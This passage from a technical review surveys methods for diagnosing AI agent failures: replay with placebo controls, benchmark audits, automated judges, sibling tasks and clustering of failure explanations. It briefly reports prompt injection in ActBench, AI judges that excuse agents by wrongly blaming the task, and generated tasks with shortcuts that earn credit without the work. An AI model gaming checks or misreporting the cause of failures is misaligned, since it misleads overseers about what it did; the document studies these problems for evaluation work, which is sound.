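Shapley values also work for Run F, where either error alone would cause the failure. With the same 30% chance of repeating each error, the run fails 51% of the time if neither original action is kept and every time if at least one is. Each step gets 24.5 points, even though correcting only one would not have saved the run.

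The method can require too much computation to run in full. A run with 30 steps has more than a billion combinations of steps, so Shah estimates the shares from a random sample of the orders in which the steps could be restored. The published checks use artificial models with known answers, and the method doesn't yet cover real tools whose actions have lasting effects.

### Why a successful replay needs a control

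An agent that gets another try may succeed by luck. To see how much outcomes vary, Luan and colleagues reran 54 tasks that teams of agents had completed successfully, three times each, without changing anything. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once, even though the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was zero.

A failed task can also succeed on a rerun by luck. Luan and colleagues reran 536 failed tasks from the start, up to three times each, and 6.9% succeeded without any diagnosis. Two methods that gave the agents feedback on their failed answers did worse, at 4.3% and 3.7%. In one successful rerun, the agents had to find how often Chicago had snow on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never obtained the weather records, but guessed 30% based on general historical patterns, and the checker accepted it.

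If a restarted agent has a 20% chance of succeeding regardless of any changes, three useless corrections would pass CausalFlow's rule 49% of the time, and a useless edit would pass DoVer's rule about 10% of the time.

ReplayRCA therefore runs a control, which it calls a placebo. It restores the same state, replays the agent's *original* action, and lets the agent continue from there. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

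ρ(*t*, *a*′) = (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the original action at step *t* and *a*′ is its replacement. *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* succeeds and 0 if it fails, and each sum covers *k* continuations. ReplayRCA uses five continuations for each action and reports the score in percentage points.

ReplayRCA uses tasks set in the simulated back office of an online shop. A diagnosing model reads a whole failed run, then chooses one step and one replacement action. ReplayRCA deletes or shortens the free text in that action so that the model can't use it to send the agent a plan.

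In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued several refunds, sent the customer an email at step 43 and finished at step 44. The checker rejected the run because the email was missing or incomplete. Different models proposed different repairs:

| Proposed repair | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email (seven models, including Grok 4.7) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
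| Step 34: look up a particular order (Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

For the email, the calculation is 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, or 80 percentage points. With the proposed larger refund, the agent succeeded in none of five runs. Without the control, this would only have suggested that the repair didn't help. But when the agent issued its original refund and then wrote a fresh email, it succeeded in three of five runs, so the larger refund probably caused failures in runs that would have recovered.

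Five continuations of each action give only a rough answer about a single failure. The repair succeeded three times and the original action never did, but if the change had made no difference, all three successes would still have come from the repair one time in 12. An analyst who tests hundreds of failures this way will see many such coincidences.

### What models could repair

To find suitable failures, ReplayRCA had small models make 792 first attempts at generated tasks. Of these, 124 were clean failures, meaning the model failed without a technical fault and without running out of steps. The same model then tried each of those tasks twice more. In 78 cases the failure was systematic, meaning at least two of the three attempts failed.

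The next stage removed failures that often disappeared on replay. For each run, it replayed the agent's original action five times at the first point where the agent was about to do something irreversible, such as issuing a refund. The 62 remaining runs recovered in at most one of the five replays and averaged 66 steps.

Among the 13 models that diagnosed these failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from +40 to +63. No two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The results do show that a single well-chosen action can often rescue a run that would otherwise fail, at least for these agents and tasks. One agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures.

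The control mattered most for badly chosen steps. Replaying the original action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time, so without a control, a diagnosis that changed nothing would still have scored points. The control lowered Grok 4.7's score by only 4.5 points but DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 10.9, which moved DeepSeek V4 Pro from fourth place to ninth.

In 5 of the 62 failures, no model repaired the run in any continuation. Some runs, such as Run F, contain several independent mistakes, and one action may not be enough to fix them. Consistent with this, the average score was +13.4 on the 13 failures where the checker found three or more kinds of fault, compared with +73.5 on the 12 where the only faults were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete email.

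The step at which the model acts also affects its score. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to act at the last one. Naming the last step can match many labels, but one action there may come too late to undo the damage. Still, in the 117 cases where models chose the last step themselves, 90% of continuations succeeded. Most of those failed runs were missing a single action at the end, much like Run A.

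Luan and colleagues also compared places to intervene in web tasks. Intervening at the last step repaired 1.3% of failures, at a random step 3.7%, and at a step with visible signs of trouble 20.1%. Only the interventions at steps with signs of trouble included advice tailored to those signs, so some of the improvement may be due to the advice rather than the choice of step.

### A repair point need not be the earliest cause

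ReplayRCA gives the example of an agent that skips the company's refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 or issue the right refund at step 40 could fix the run. Either repair can get full marks, but only step 5 would count as correct if the label were the earliest correctable step.

If the agent works out the right refund after reading the policy, it had the ability but lacked the information. When the diagnosing model supplies the refund instead, that model has done part of the agent's work, so the success doesn't show why the agent got it wrong. Both kinds of repair were common in ReplayRCA, where 419 of the diagnoses compared made the agent read something and 373 redid a faulty operation. Their average scores were +41.1 and +46.5, respectively.

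How often a model agrees with others about the responsible step is also a poor predictor of how well it repairs failures. GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most common choice for 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth on repairs. Ma and colleagues likewise found that several different edits could each rescue the same run.

When counting weaknesses, analysts can't tell whether two failures have the same cause just from the step at which each run was repaired. Two runs in which the agent skipped the same policy would look different if one was repaired at step 5 and the other at step 40. Analysts would do better to group runs by testing the same kind of change in both, such as making the agent read the policy.

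### Whether the restored run is the same run

A replay can mislead if the restored state differs from the original. Developers often check a snapshot with a hash, a short code computed from its contents. If two snapshots have the same hash, their contents are almost certainly identical, but the hash doesn't cover anything the snapshot left out.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested how much a replay differs from the original run in an environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the agent with a fixed script so that any difference would come from the environment. They saved snapshots at 24 points, restored each one, and compared what followed with the original run.

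The snapshots had identical hashes, and each restored program started from the same random seed as the original. Even so, the restored run diverged in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time.

A seed fixes a list of random numbers, which the program uses in order. The original run had already used some of them by the time of the snapshot, but the restored program started again at the top of the list. A tool that had worked at step 12 in the original run could therefore fail at step 12 in the replay. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the list, all 24 replays matched the original run at both failure rates. Repeating the recorded actions from the start also worked, because it used up the same random numbers.

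The common check of comparing copies restored from the same snapshot would have missed the fault. Five such copies always matched because they all restarted the list in the same place. Only a comparison with the original run, or with one rebuilt from the beginning, revealed the difference.

The practical effect is less clear. The script retried failed tool calls until they worked, so the final grade never changed in these tests. The experiment didn't include a real agent, which might give up after a failed call or take a different route.

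Models also introduce variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests again, with the same seed, to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four replies they could compare matched the original, while all 34 replies matched on a system they ran themselves. An analyst using a hosted model usually can't reproduce one exact continuation and has to compare success rates over many. ReplayRCA's control helps because both sets of continuations start from the same restored state. If that state differs from the original, the comparison still measures the effect of the change, but in a slightly different run from the one that failed.

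### Whether replay is worth the cost

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that labeling a finished transcript can't separate a cause of failure from something that occurred alongside it. A label such as "did not check its work" explains little if successful runs lack a check just as often. Even if the label is more common in failed runs, something else could cause both the missing check and the failure, such as a harder task that leaves the agent less time to check. In a replay, the analyst can add the check to the same run and see whether the outcome changes.

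One example comes from ActBench, a collection of tests in which attackers try to make agents do something unsafe. Replies from online services carried the attack in 84.9% of the runs with unsafe actions, but they also carried it in 84.6% of the classifiable test tasks. The high share among unsafe runs therefore does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to such replies. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the data showed no clear difference between attacks in service replies and attacks in local files.

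Comparing failures with successes would expose the problem in ActBench without any replay. It wouldn't settle cases where harder tasks produce both the label and the failure, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp are right that claims about causes need stronger evidence. They would accept a method that takes less compute than replaying every failure, such as a judge, if its answers matched the replay results on a representative set of cases.

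That allowance matters because replay takes a lot of computation. With five continuations for the change and five for the control, testing one suspected step in each of 1,000 failures takes 10,000 continuations. At ReplayRCA's average of about six agent steps per continuation, that would be about 63,000 calls to the agent's model. Testing every step of a 66-step run would take 66 times as many continuations as testing one. ReplayRCA used small models as agents, and estimates that leading models would need ten to a hundred times as much computation per intervention.

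Many environments can't be restored. An agent may have emailed a real customer or changed a database that other people use, and websites change. In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run, because the system had sent too many requests. Their recorded replies can reproduce what the agents saw before the chosen step, but everything after that step depends on the live web. Across 536 failures, replay reproduced the same failure 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.0% for starting over.

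Old logs often lack the information needed for a replay. Ma and colleagues couldn't use the failures published with Who&When because the logs contained messages but not the state of the system. They had to add a way to save and restore each step, then run the tasks again to collect new failures. Replayable failures therefore come mostly from simulations and specially prepared systems, where agents may have different problems than they do on live services.

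A sensible compromise is to have a judge propose causes for all the failures and then replay a random sample from each large group. *REFLECT* (2026) combines judging and replay for individual runs, testing a suspected step through replay and using the result to revise the diagnosis. Suppose a judge attributes a group of 60 failures to a missing save. The analyst picks ten at random, inserts the save, and runs the control for each. If the save clearly rescues all ten, the analyst can be about 95% confident that it would rescue at least 74% of the group. If it rescues only four, the label probably covers several causes, and the analyst should split the group rather than count it as one weakness.

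## Faults of the agent, faults of the test, and failures that do not recur

A replay can show that a run would have succeeded if the agent had saved the file, but that does not prove the agent has a weakness. The test may be at fault because its instructions never asked for a file, or the failure may be a one-off, with the agent saving its work in each of the next hundred runs. An analyst should exclude both kinds of failure before grouping the rest.

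### Where the fault can lie

Raj and colleagues' division into model, harness, environment and grader (here, the checker) is a good starting point. The model and harness make up the agent, and the environment and checker are parts of the test.

| Fault in | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The task was possible and the model had what it needed, but it acted wrongly | In Run A, the model never tries to save the report |
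| Harness | The software around the model lost information, altered an action or stopped the run too early | The harness cuts off a long table, so the model adds up only half the rows |
| Environment | The files, tools, permissions or services don't match what the task requires | The instructions say to inspect a project's history with the program git, but git isn't installed |
| Checker | The checker rejects correct work, accepts wrong work or tests something nobody asked for | The checker rejects a correct output because it lacks a final line break |

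The environment and checker examples come from Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*.

Faulty instructions don't have their own row because they usually show up as a mismatch with the checker. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, asked agents to speed up a database query. Its checker also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions never mentioned, so an agent that failed only because it altered the file had done nothing wrong. The maintainers added the rule to the instructions, though they could have relaxed the checker instead.

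### Broken tasks take up a growing share of failures

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit that found this fault. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had gone through human review and attempts to cheat it before release, yet 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. Of those 28, 57% had a mismatch between instructions and checker, and 43% had "task drift", meaning that a software package, website or other outside dependency had changed since release. In 29%, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight. Some tasks had more than one fault.

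Other audits found similar rates. Wang and colleagues' automated auditor reported major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, and in 20.6% of those that test agents and tool use. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

Broken tasks can make up a much larger share of failures than of tasks. If 20 of 100 tasks are impossible to pass, an agent that solves 70% of the other 80 fails 24 of them plus the 20 broken ones, so 45% of its failures come from broken tasks. A better agent that solves 90% of those 80 fails 8 of them plus the same 20, which raises the share to 71%. Checking the tests therefore matters more as agents improve.

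Most real defects are less drastic than this. In Terminal-Bench, repairs raised the pass rates of five tasks from at most 15% to over 50%, and these five account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates among the repaired tasks. Some repairs made tasks harder because the old checker had accepted wrong solutions.

### The blocked write and the timeout

In Run C, the sandbox blocked the agent from saving the report. An analyst can start by running the task's reference solution in the same sandbox. If the reference solution can't save the file either, the environment is at fault. If it can, the agent may have picked the wrong folder, or the harness may have run the agent's commands under an account with fewer permissions than the reference solution had. To rule out the permissions problem, the analyst has to write the file through the harness.

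The check also has to be recent, since a sandbox that accepted the file last spring may reject it now. Buchanan and colleagues found that cheap language-model auditors agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions instead.

Run D, which ran out of time, matters because timeouts ended more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired benchmark. The share ranged from 18% in the Gemini CLI harness to 68% in the Claude Code harness, although the two ran different models.

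For tasks with tight limits, the auditors set a floor of at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and checker need. By that rule, if they need 20 minutes and Run D had 25, the environment is at fault. If Run D had two hours, the agent was far slower than necessary, and it remains to be seen whether the model or the harness made it slow. The harness can make a large difference. Huang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5 timed out in 46% of its runs in a harness called Terminus 2, but in only 12% to 13% in three others. (Each harness had its own search, so the tasks weren't identical.)

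Giving the agent more time helps separate slowness from inability. With GPT-5.4, Terminus 2 scored about 20 percentage points below OpenAI's harness, Codex. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit 32-fold. If Run D produces a correct report under a longer limit, the agent can do the task but is slow, which is a weakness only if its users have deadlines similar to the original limit. If it produces a wrong total, the timeout was hiding another error, and the failure belongs with other wrong totals.

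### Judges that make excuses for the agent

These checks take too long to do by hand for a thousand failures. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang describe AutoTriage, a 2026 system that uses a language model to sort failures. Its taxonomy separates agent limitations from task defects, which include ambiguous specifications, broken environments and flaky tests (tests that can pass or fail without any change to the code). The model investigates each failed coding run in a sandbox, where it can run code and the tests and analyse error logs.

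Human annotators agreed closely on this question, with a kappa of 0.929. Hu and colleagues then compared nine automated judges, testing three models at three levels of access (text only, read-only files and the full sandbox). The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with the full sandbox, reached a kappa of 0.833. Being able to run code didn't help every model equally. A second version of *Verifying the Verifiers* found significantly different rates of task defects in the two benchmarks it annotated, so an analyst can't assume that one benchmark's rate applies to another.

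When the weaker judges were wrong, they mostly blamed the task for the agent's errors, building a plausible defence of the agent instead of finding the root cause. For Run A, such a judge might argue that the user only wanted to know the total, so a message was good enough.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 failures are the agent's fault and 200 come from task defects. A judge labels all 200 defects correctly but also labels 59 of the agent's errors as task defects, so 94.1% of its labels are correct. Chance alone would give 64.5% agreement with these proportions, so kappa is (0.941 − 0.645) / (1 − 0.645), or about 0.83. Even a judge as good as the best one could therefore lower the number of failures attributed to the agent from 800 to 741. A judge that mislabels one in five of the agent's errors would lower it to 640, and its kappa would be about 0.62.

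Other judges have the opposite bias. In Raj and colleagues' collection of 50 long records, Opus 4.8 found only 5% of the benchmark faults on its first pass, though it reported no false ones. It found 50% after searching further. Wang and colleagues' auditor found 83% of the faults in the same records, but only 51% of the faults it reported were real.

| Judge | Failures left to group | Agent errors wrongly removed | Task defects left in |
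|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| Excuses 59 agent errors | 741 | 59 | 0 |
| Excuses 160 agent errors | 640 | 160 | 0 |
| Finds 5% of defects, with no false accusations | 990 | 0 | 190 |
| Finds 50% of defects, with no false accusations | 900 | 0 | 100 |

The effect on the number of *weaknesses* depends on which failures the judge gets wrong. If it excuses a random fifth of the agent's errors, a weakness with ten failures will almost certainly keep several of them. But a judge that accepts an excuse once will probably accept it again, which could remove all ten failures and take the weakness off the list. Missed defects add false weaknesses. If the 190 remaining defects come from a dozen broken tasks, they could form a dozen groups that have nothing to do with the agent.

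### Checking the tests before the agent runs

An automated search is especially likely to collect broken tests, because it looks for tasks that the agent fails. ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues' search system, therefore checks each generated task first. The reference solution must pass, and doing nothing must fail. The model that built the task then reviews it in a separate session, comparing the instructions with the checker and looking for shortcuts.

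Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, the first check rejected 349 candidates and the review rejected another 638. The reviewer most often found a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work, which happened in 565 rounds. In 255 rounds, the checker imposed a requirement that the instructions didn't state. Shortcuts hide failures because an agent that takes one passes, so of these two faults only the unstated requirements inflate a failure count.

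Huang and colleagues then classified 940 of the remaining failures. Of these, 95.0% (about 893) were substantive, meaning that they concerned the task itself, 3.1% (about 29) were harness-related, and 1.9% (about 18) were format-related.

The 95.0% may include some failures caused by flawed tasks rather than by the agent. In a manual audit of 20 randomly chosen tasks, one had a wrong expected answer, and six had either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format. For example, some checkers required a particular spacing or order of fields that the instructions didn't specify. Not every failure on a flawed task is the task's fault, since an agent can fail for an unrelated reason. But if the expected total is wrong and the agent reports the right one, the result looks like a substantive failure. The reference solution passed in all nine of the audited tasks that every agent had failed, so those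 tasks were at least possible.

### Failing by chance

Even with a sound test, a failure may not happen again when the task is rerun. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on 500 programming tasks, ten times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. Results varied from run to run even at temperature zero, and two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text.

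One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. It therefore failed 65.6% of tasks on an average attempt and 47.1% on all five. This means that 72% of its single-attempt failures (47.1/65.6) were on tasks it never solved, and the other 28% were on tasks it solved in at least one of the other four attempts. By the same calculation, the latter share was 35% for a stronger agent, Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness.

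An agent's score on the same task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. According to *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), run-to-run noise accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts.

A failure that happens only sometimes still has a cause. An agent that forgets to save one report in ten has a mild weakness, and rerunning a task once or twice will usually miss it. Repeat attempts like ReplayRCA's can show that an agent often fails the same task, but not whether it makes the same error on other tasks, which it must do for the error to count as a weakness.

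### Sibling tasks

ProbeAgent tests for recurrence by building sibling tasks, which are new tasks that keep the suspected trigger of a failure and change the surroundings. For Run A, the procedure would go as follows:

1. A language model explains the failure by naming the error, the point where it occurred, the condition that triggered it and a correction. Here, the agent stopped without saving after it had computed the total, and the trigger was having to deliver a file after a computation.
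2. ProbeAgent builds new tasks with the same trigger but a different subject, data source, set of tools or output format. One might ask for rainfall averages from a database as a JSON file. Each new task has to pass the same checks as any other.
3. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times.
4. A language model compares each attempt with the original explanation. A missing save counts as a recurrence, but a wrong average or a failed write doesn't.

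If *m* is the number of siblings tested, the recurrence rate is

ρ/*m* = (1/*m*) Σ *y*ⱼ

where *y*ⱼ is 1 if the error appears in any attempt at sibling *j* and 0 otherwise. An error that appears in all three attempts at one sibling therefore counts once. ProbeAgent attributes the error to the agent's behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, and it requires at least three siblings for any verdict.

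The search produced 239 explanations and tested 119 of them within its budget:

| Verdict | Rule | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behaviour | Recurs in at least two thirds of three or more siblings | 20 |
| Weak | Recurs in some siblings, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Task-specific | Recurs in none of three or more siblings | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than three siblings | 25 |

Only 21% of the 94 explanations with enough siblings met the criterion. The criterion is still fairly lenient, because a sibling counts if the error recurs in just one of three attempts. "Agent behaviour" can therefore describe an error that the agent usually avoids. For example, an agent that makes an error in 30% of attempts has a 66% chance of making it at least once in three tries at a sibling, and a 73% chance of doing so in at least two siblings out of three.

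The rule also doesn't compare the siblings with similar tasks that lack the trigger. If the agent forgets to save files whether or not it has computed anything, the error will recur on the siblings and be confirmed, but the explanation will be too narrow.

Run C shows how the method handles a fault in the environment. If the sandbox blocks every write, no reference solution can deliver the file, so a sibling with the same restriction fails validation and the agent never attempts it. If files can be written to another folder, the sibling is valid, but it now tests whether the agent looks for that folder. For Run D, siblings would help only after someone had worked out why the agent was slow, because "the task takes a long time" is too vague to be a useful trigger.

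### The 48 errors that never came back

ProbeAgent labels these cases "task-specific" on the assumption, which may well be right, that the failure depended on something peculiar to the original task. Perhaps the sales table in Run A ended with the words "report complete", which the agent took to mean that the file already existed. A rainfall database wouldn't contain that line, so the agent would save its report as usual. The failure was real, but it is poor evidence of a general tendency.

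The explanation could also have been wrong. Suppose the agent forgot the file because the request was at the start of a very long conversation, but the explanation mentions only a computation followed by a file. The siblings can then be short conversations that fit the explanation but lack the real trigger, so the error doesn't recur.

Or the siblings may have been poor tests. If the agent gets stuck on the rainfall query, it never has a result that it could forget to save. The judge correctly records that the missing save didn't recur, but that is weak evidence of what the agent does once it has an answer.

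Some of the 48 may be mild weaknesses that didn't show up. An agent that makes an error in 10% of attempts has a 39% chance of avoiding it in all nine attempts at three siblings.

An analyst could separate some of these cases by rerunning the original task ten times. If the agent now saves the report every time, the first failure was probably a rare event. If it keeps failing, the analyst could then remove the supposed trigger and change nothing else, for instance by giving the agent the total so that it only has to write the file. If the agent still doesn't save the report, the explanation had the wrong trigger and the siblings tested the wrong thing. If it does save the report, the trigger matters in that task, and running a few more siblings would show whether it matters in other tasks.

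## Grouping failures by explained cause

After setting aside faulty tests and one-off failures, an analyst still has to decide which of the remaining failures share a cause. Several systems have a language model explain each failure, then group the explanations instead of the logs. This gives them text to compare even when an agent failed because it didn't do something, such as save its work.

ProbeAgent groups failures this way and also tests errors on sibling tasks. Huang and colleagues applied it to their 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness, counting diagnosed errors, not runs.

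### What an explanation contains

ProbeAgent's explanations have four parts, written *e* = (*b*, ℓ, τ, δ). To fill them in for Run C, suppose the agent's instructions named a second folder that accepts files, so the agent could have delivered the report there.

| Part | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b*, the wrong or missing action | Never saves the report | Never saves the report | Gives up after the sandbox refuses the file |
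| ℓ, the point in the task | After computing the total | After the database query | While saving the report |
| τ, the trigger | The task requires a file after a computation | The task requires a file after a computation | The first folder doesn't accept files |
| δ, the correction | Write the result to the file | Write the result to the file | Save to the second folder |

The explanations for Runs A and B differ only in where the error occurred. Run C ends with the same missing file but has a different trigger and correction, so a method that compares explanations has a good chance of separating it from the other two.

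### Measuring how similar two explanations are

ProbeAgent combines the parts of each explanation with a short summary of the failure, and an embedding model from Google turns the combined text into a list of numbers, called a vector. The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when at right angles and −1 when in opposite directions.

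Raw embeddings make almost all failures look alike, since every explanation is about an agent that did something wrong. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) describes the general problem: text embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can seem similar. ProbeAgent therefore subtracts the average embedding of the whole collection before comparing failures, a step called centring:

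ψ(*r*) = (φ(*r*) − φ̄) / ‖φ(*r*) − φ̄‖

sim(*r*, *r*′) = ψ(*r*) · ψ(*r*′)

Here φ(*r*) is the embedding of failure *r*, φ̄ is the average, and the division rescales each result to length 1.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and those of two failures were (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, almost entirely because of the 3 they share. If the average embedding is (3, 0), subtracting it removes the shared 3 and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1.

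Huang and colleagues tested centring on 12 failures they had sorted by hand into three groups. Before centring, the average similarity was 0.704 within groups and 0.656 between them. Afterwards it was 0.027 and −0.135, so the gap grew from 0.048 to 0.162. This is encouraging, but a wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that fewer pairs end up on the wrong side of a threshold, because centring also spreads all the similarities over a wider range.

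A drawback of rescaling is that it magnifies quirks of wording when a failure is close to the average, because subtracting the average leaves only a small remainder to stretch to length 1. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that centring followed by rescaling can reverse a real difference between groups if one group lies closer to the average than the other. Similarity scores should therefore be trusted least for very typical failures.

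### Deciding which pairs to link

The 1,244 failures form 773,146 pairs, far too many for a language model to read. ProbeAgent has a model judge a sample of pairs from the full range of similarity, deciding for each whether the two failures have the same mechanism. It uses the answers to set two thresholds:

- The upper threshold is the lowest similarity at or above which the judge calls at least 90% of the sampled pairs the same. ProbeAgent links all pairs in this range.
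- The lower threshold is the highest similarity at or below which the judge calls at least 98% of the sampled pairs different. ProbeAgent leaves these pairs unlinked.

The judge decides pairs that fall between the thresholds, but only if one failure is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The other pairs in this range stay unlinked. On the full collection, this left 8,655 pairs to decide, and stored answers from earlier runs covered 7,150 of them.

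The upper threshold was 0.630 for a collection of 664 failures, 0.592 for 940 and 0.568 for 1,244. Whether ProbeAgent links two failures automatically therefore depends partly on the other failures in the collection.

### How chains merge different failures

Links between pairs don't yet make good groups. Consider three invented failures:

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| X | Computes the total, states it and stops |
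| Y | Computes the total, announces that it will save the report, and stops |
| Z | Announces that it will query the database, and stops before running a query |

Suppose failures X and Y are similar because both agents finished the computation and saved nothing, and Y and Z are similar because both agents announced an action and didn't take it. If a group includes every failure that is similar to any other member, all three end up together, even though X and Z have little in common. This is called chaining, and in a large collection a few such similarities can join hundreds of unrelated failures.

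ProbeAgent tries to prevent this with a check on each group *K* of two or more failures:

*d*ᵢₙ(*K*) − *d*ₒᵤₜ(*K*) ≥ μ

*d*ᵢₙ is the average similarity of all pairs in the group, *d*ₒᵤₜ is the highest similarity between any member and any failure outside the group, and μ is the required margin. If a group fails the check, ProbeAgent removes its weakest links one at a time until it splits into smaller groups, then checks each of them.

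Suppose the similarity is 0.70 for X and Y, 0.66 for Y and Z, and 0.20 for X and Z. The average is 0.52. If the closest outsider has a similarity of 0.55 to one of the three, the difference is −0.03 and the group fails. Removing the link between Y and Z leaves X and Y together, with Z as their closest outsider. The difference is now 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04, which passes with the margin of 0.02 that Huang and colleagues used for their main results. With the margin of 0.05 that they used to test the parts of the method, X and Y would separate as well.

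Y could reasonably belong with either neighbour. ProbeAgent puts each failure in exactly one group, so a 0.04 difference in similarity determines which neighbour Y is grouped with.

The check can also fail to break an isolated chain, because it compares the group with its surroundings rather than X with Z. If the closest outsider to X, Y and Z had a similarity of only 0.30, the difference would be 0.22 and all three would stay together.

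It can break up good groups too. Suppose four failures have the same cause and every pair has a similarity of 0.70, but a failure outside the group has a similarity of 0.69 to one of them. The difference is only 0.01, so the group doesn't pass. When ProbeAgent splits the group, failures in different pieces still have a similarity of 0.70, the same as failures within a piece. No piece can pass, so ProbeAgent ends up with four groups of one.

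Even so, some check of this kind is necessary. Without the check, the method sorted a collection of 961 failures into 23 groups, one of which contained 650 failures. The full method produced 505 groups, 381 of them with a single failure.

### Descriptions that exclude the nearest outsiders

For each group, a language model writes a description of the shared error. The model then checks the description against every member and the 15 most similar failures outside the group. ProbeAgent accepts the description only if it fits all the members and none of those outside failures. "The agent didn't deliver a file" would fit Runs A and B, but it would also fit Run C, so ProbeAgent should reject it. The description "Stops after the computation without trying to save the result" would pass.

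In the full collection, 536 of the 565 groups received an acceptable description. One group covers eight failures in which the agent handed a customer to a human, then skipped the required closing steps. Another covers five in which the agent kept planning a tool call but never made it.

A description can pass this test without naming a cause. One group of 11 failures is described as runs the checker rejected for leaving an extra or modified file outside the permitted location. An agent could cause this by forgetting to delete a temporary file or by editing the wrong file, and those errors might need different fixes.

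Descriptions can also be too narrow. In one group of four failures, the description is that when the task requires a JSON file, the agent keeps researching until the run ends and never creates it. That may be accurate for all four, but the file format may have nothing to do with the error.

### Testing the groups on new failures

To test the descriptions, Huang and colleagues set aside a quarter of the failures before any grouping. A model then used the descriptions to assign each held-out failure to a group, or to none. The pairwise judge compared each assigned failure with the first member of its group and classified the two as having the same mechanism in 88.5% of cases.

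On the collection of 961 failures, agreement was 91.8% with the group-level check and 78.0% without it. A repeat gave 91.4% and 70.7% respectively. By contrast, having a model judge the ambiguous pairs seems to add very little, since a version that used a single similarity threshold and sent no pairs to the judge reached 92.1% agreement and produced 500 groups.

This score is better at detecting over-merging than over-splitting. Suppose 60 missing saves are spread over 20 groups. A new missing save could go into any of the 20, and the judge would agree with the placement because the first member of that group has the same cause. Agreement could be 100% even though one weakness appears on the list 20 times.

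The score also leaves out failures that the model assigned to no group, so a model can score higher by assigning only the easy ones. The held-out failures may also not differ much from the grouped ones. The collection came from 347 test environments, with about 3.6 failures per environment, so setting aside every fourth failure will often leave others from the same environment in the groups.

### One model in almost every role

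A more basic problem is that the evidence is circular. GPT-5.6 Sol explains the failures, judges the pairs, and writes and checks the descriptions. It also assigns the held-out failures and checks those assignments. Because it was one of the models tested, it explained some of its own failures. If it tends to mislabel a refused write as a forgotten save, it can repeat that error at every stage, and agreement between stages will be high even though the label is wrong.

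Huang and colleagues partly answer this with a human check. They randomly chose 30 held-out failures that ProbeAgent had assigned to groups with descriptions. They paired each failure once with its assigned description and once with the description of a similar group. Two annotators saw the 60 pairs in random order, without knowing which descriptions ProbeAgent had assigned. They could read the whole trajectory, and they judged whether each description fitted the failure.

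One annotator accepted 28 of the 30 assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, an average of 90.0%. Each rejected 25 of the 30 alternatives, or 83.3%. With only 30 cases, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93%.

This is good evidence that most descriptions match what happened in the runs, because the annotators could compare them with the record. It is weaker evidence about root causes, because the annotators considered an error they were given and didn't have to look for one that better explained the failure.

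It also doesn't show whether the groups are complete. Each annotator failed to reject five of the alternatives, either because they seemed to fit or because there wasn't enough information to decide. If two descriptions fit the same failure, their groups may represent one weakness that ProbeAgent has split. People would need to compare pairs of failures from the same group and from neighbouring groups to find out how common this is. Their judgments would give estimates of pairwise precision and recall that don't depend on GPT-5.6 Sol.

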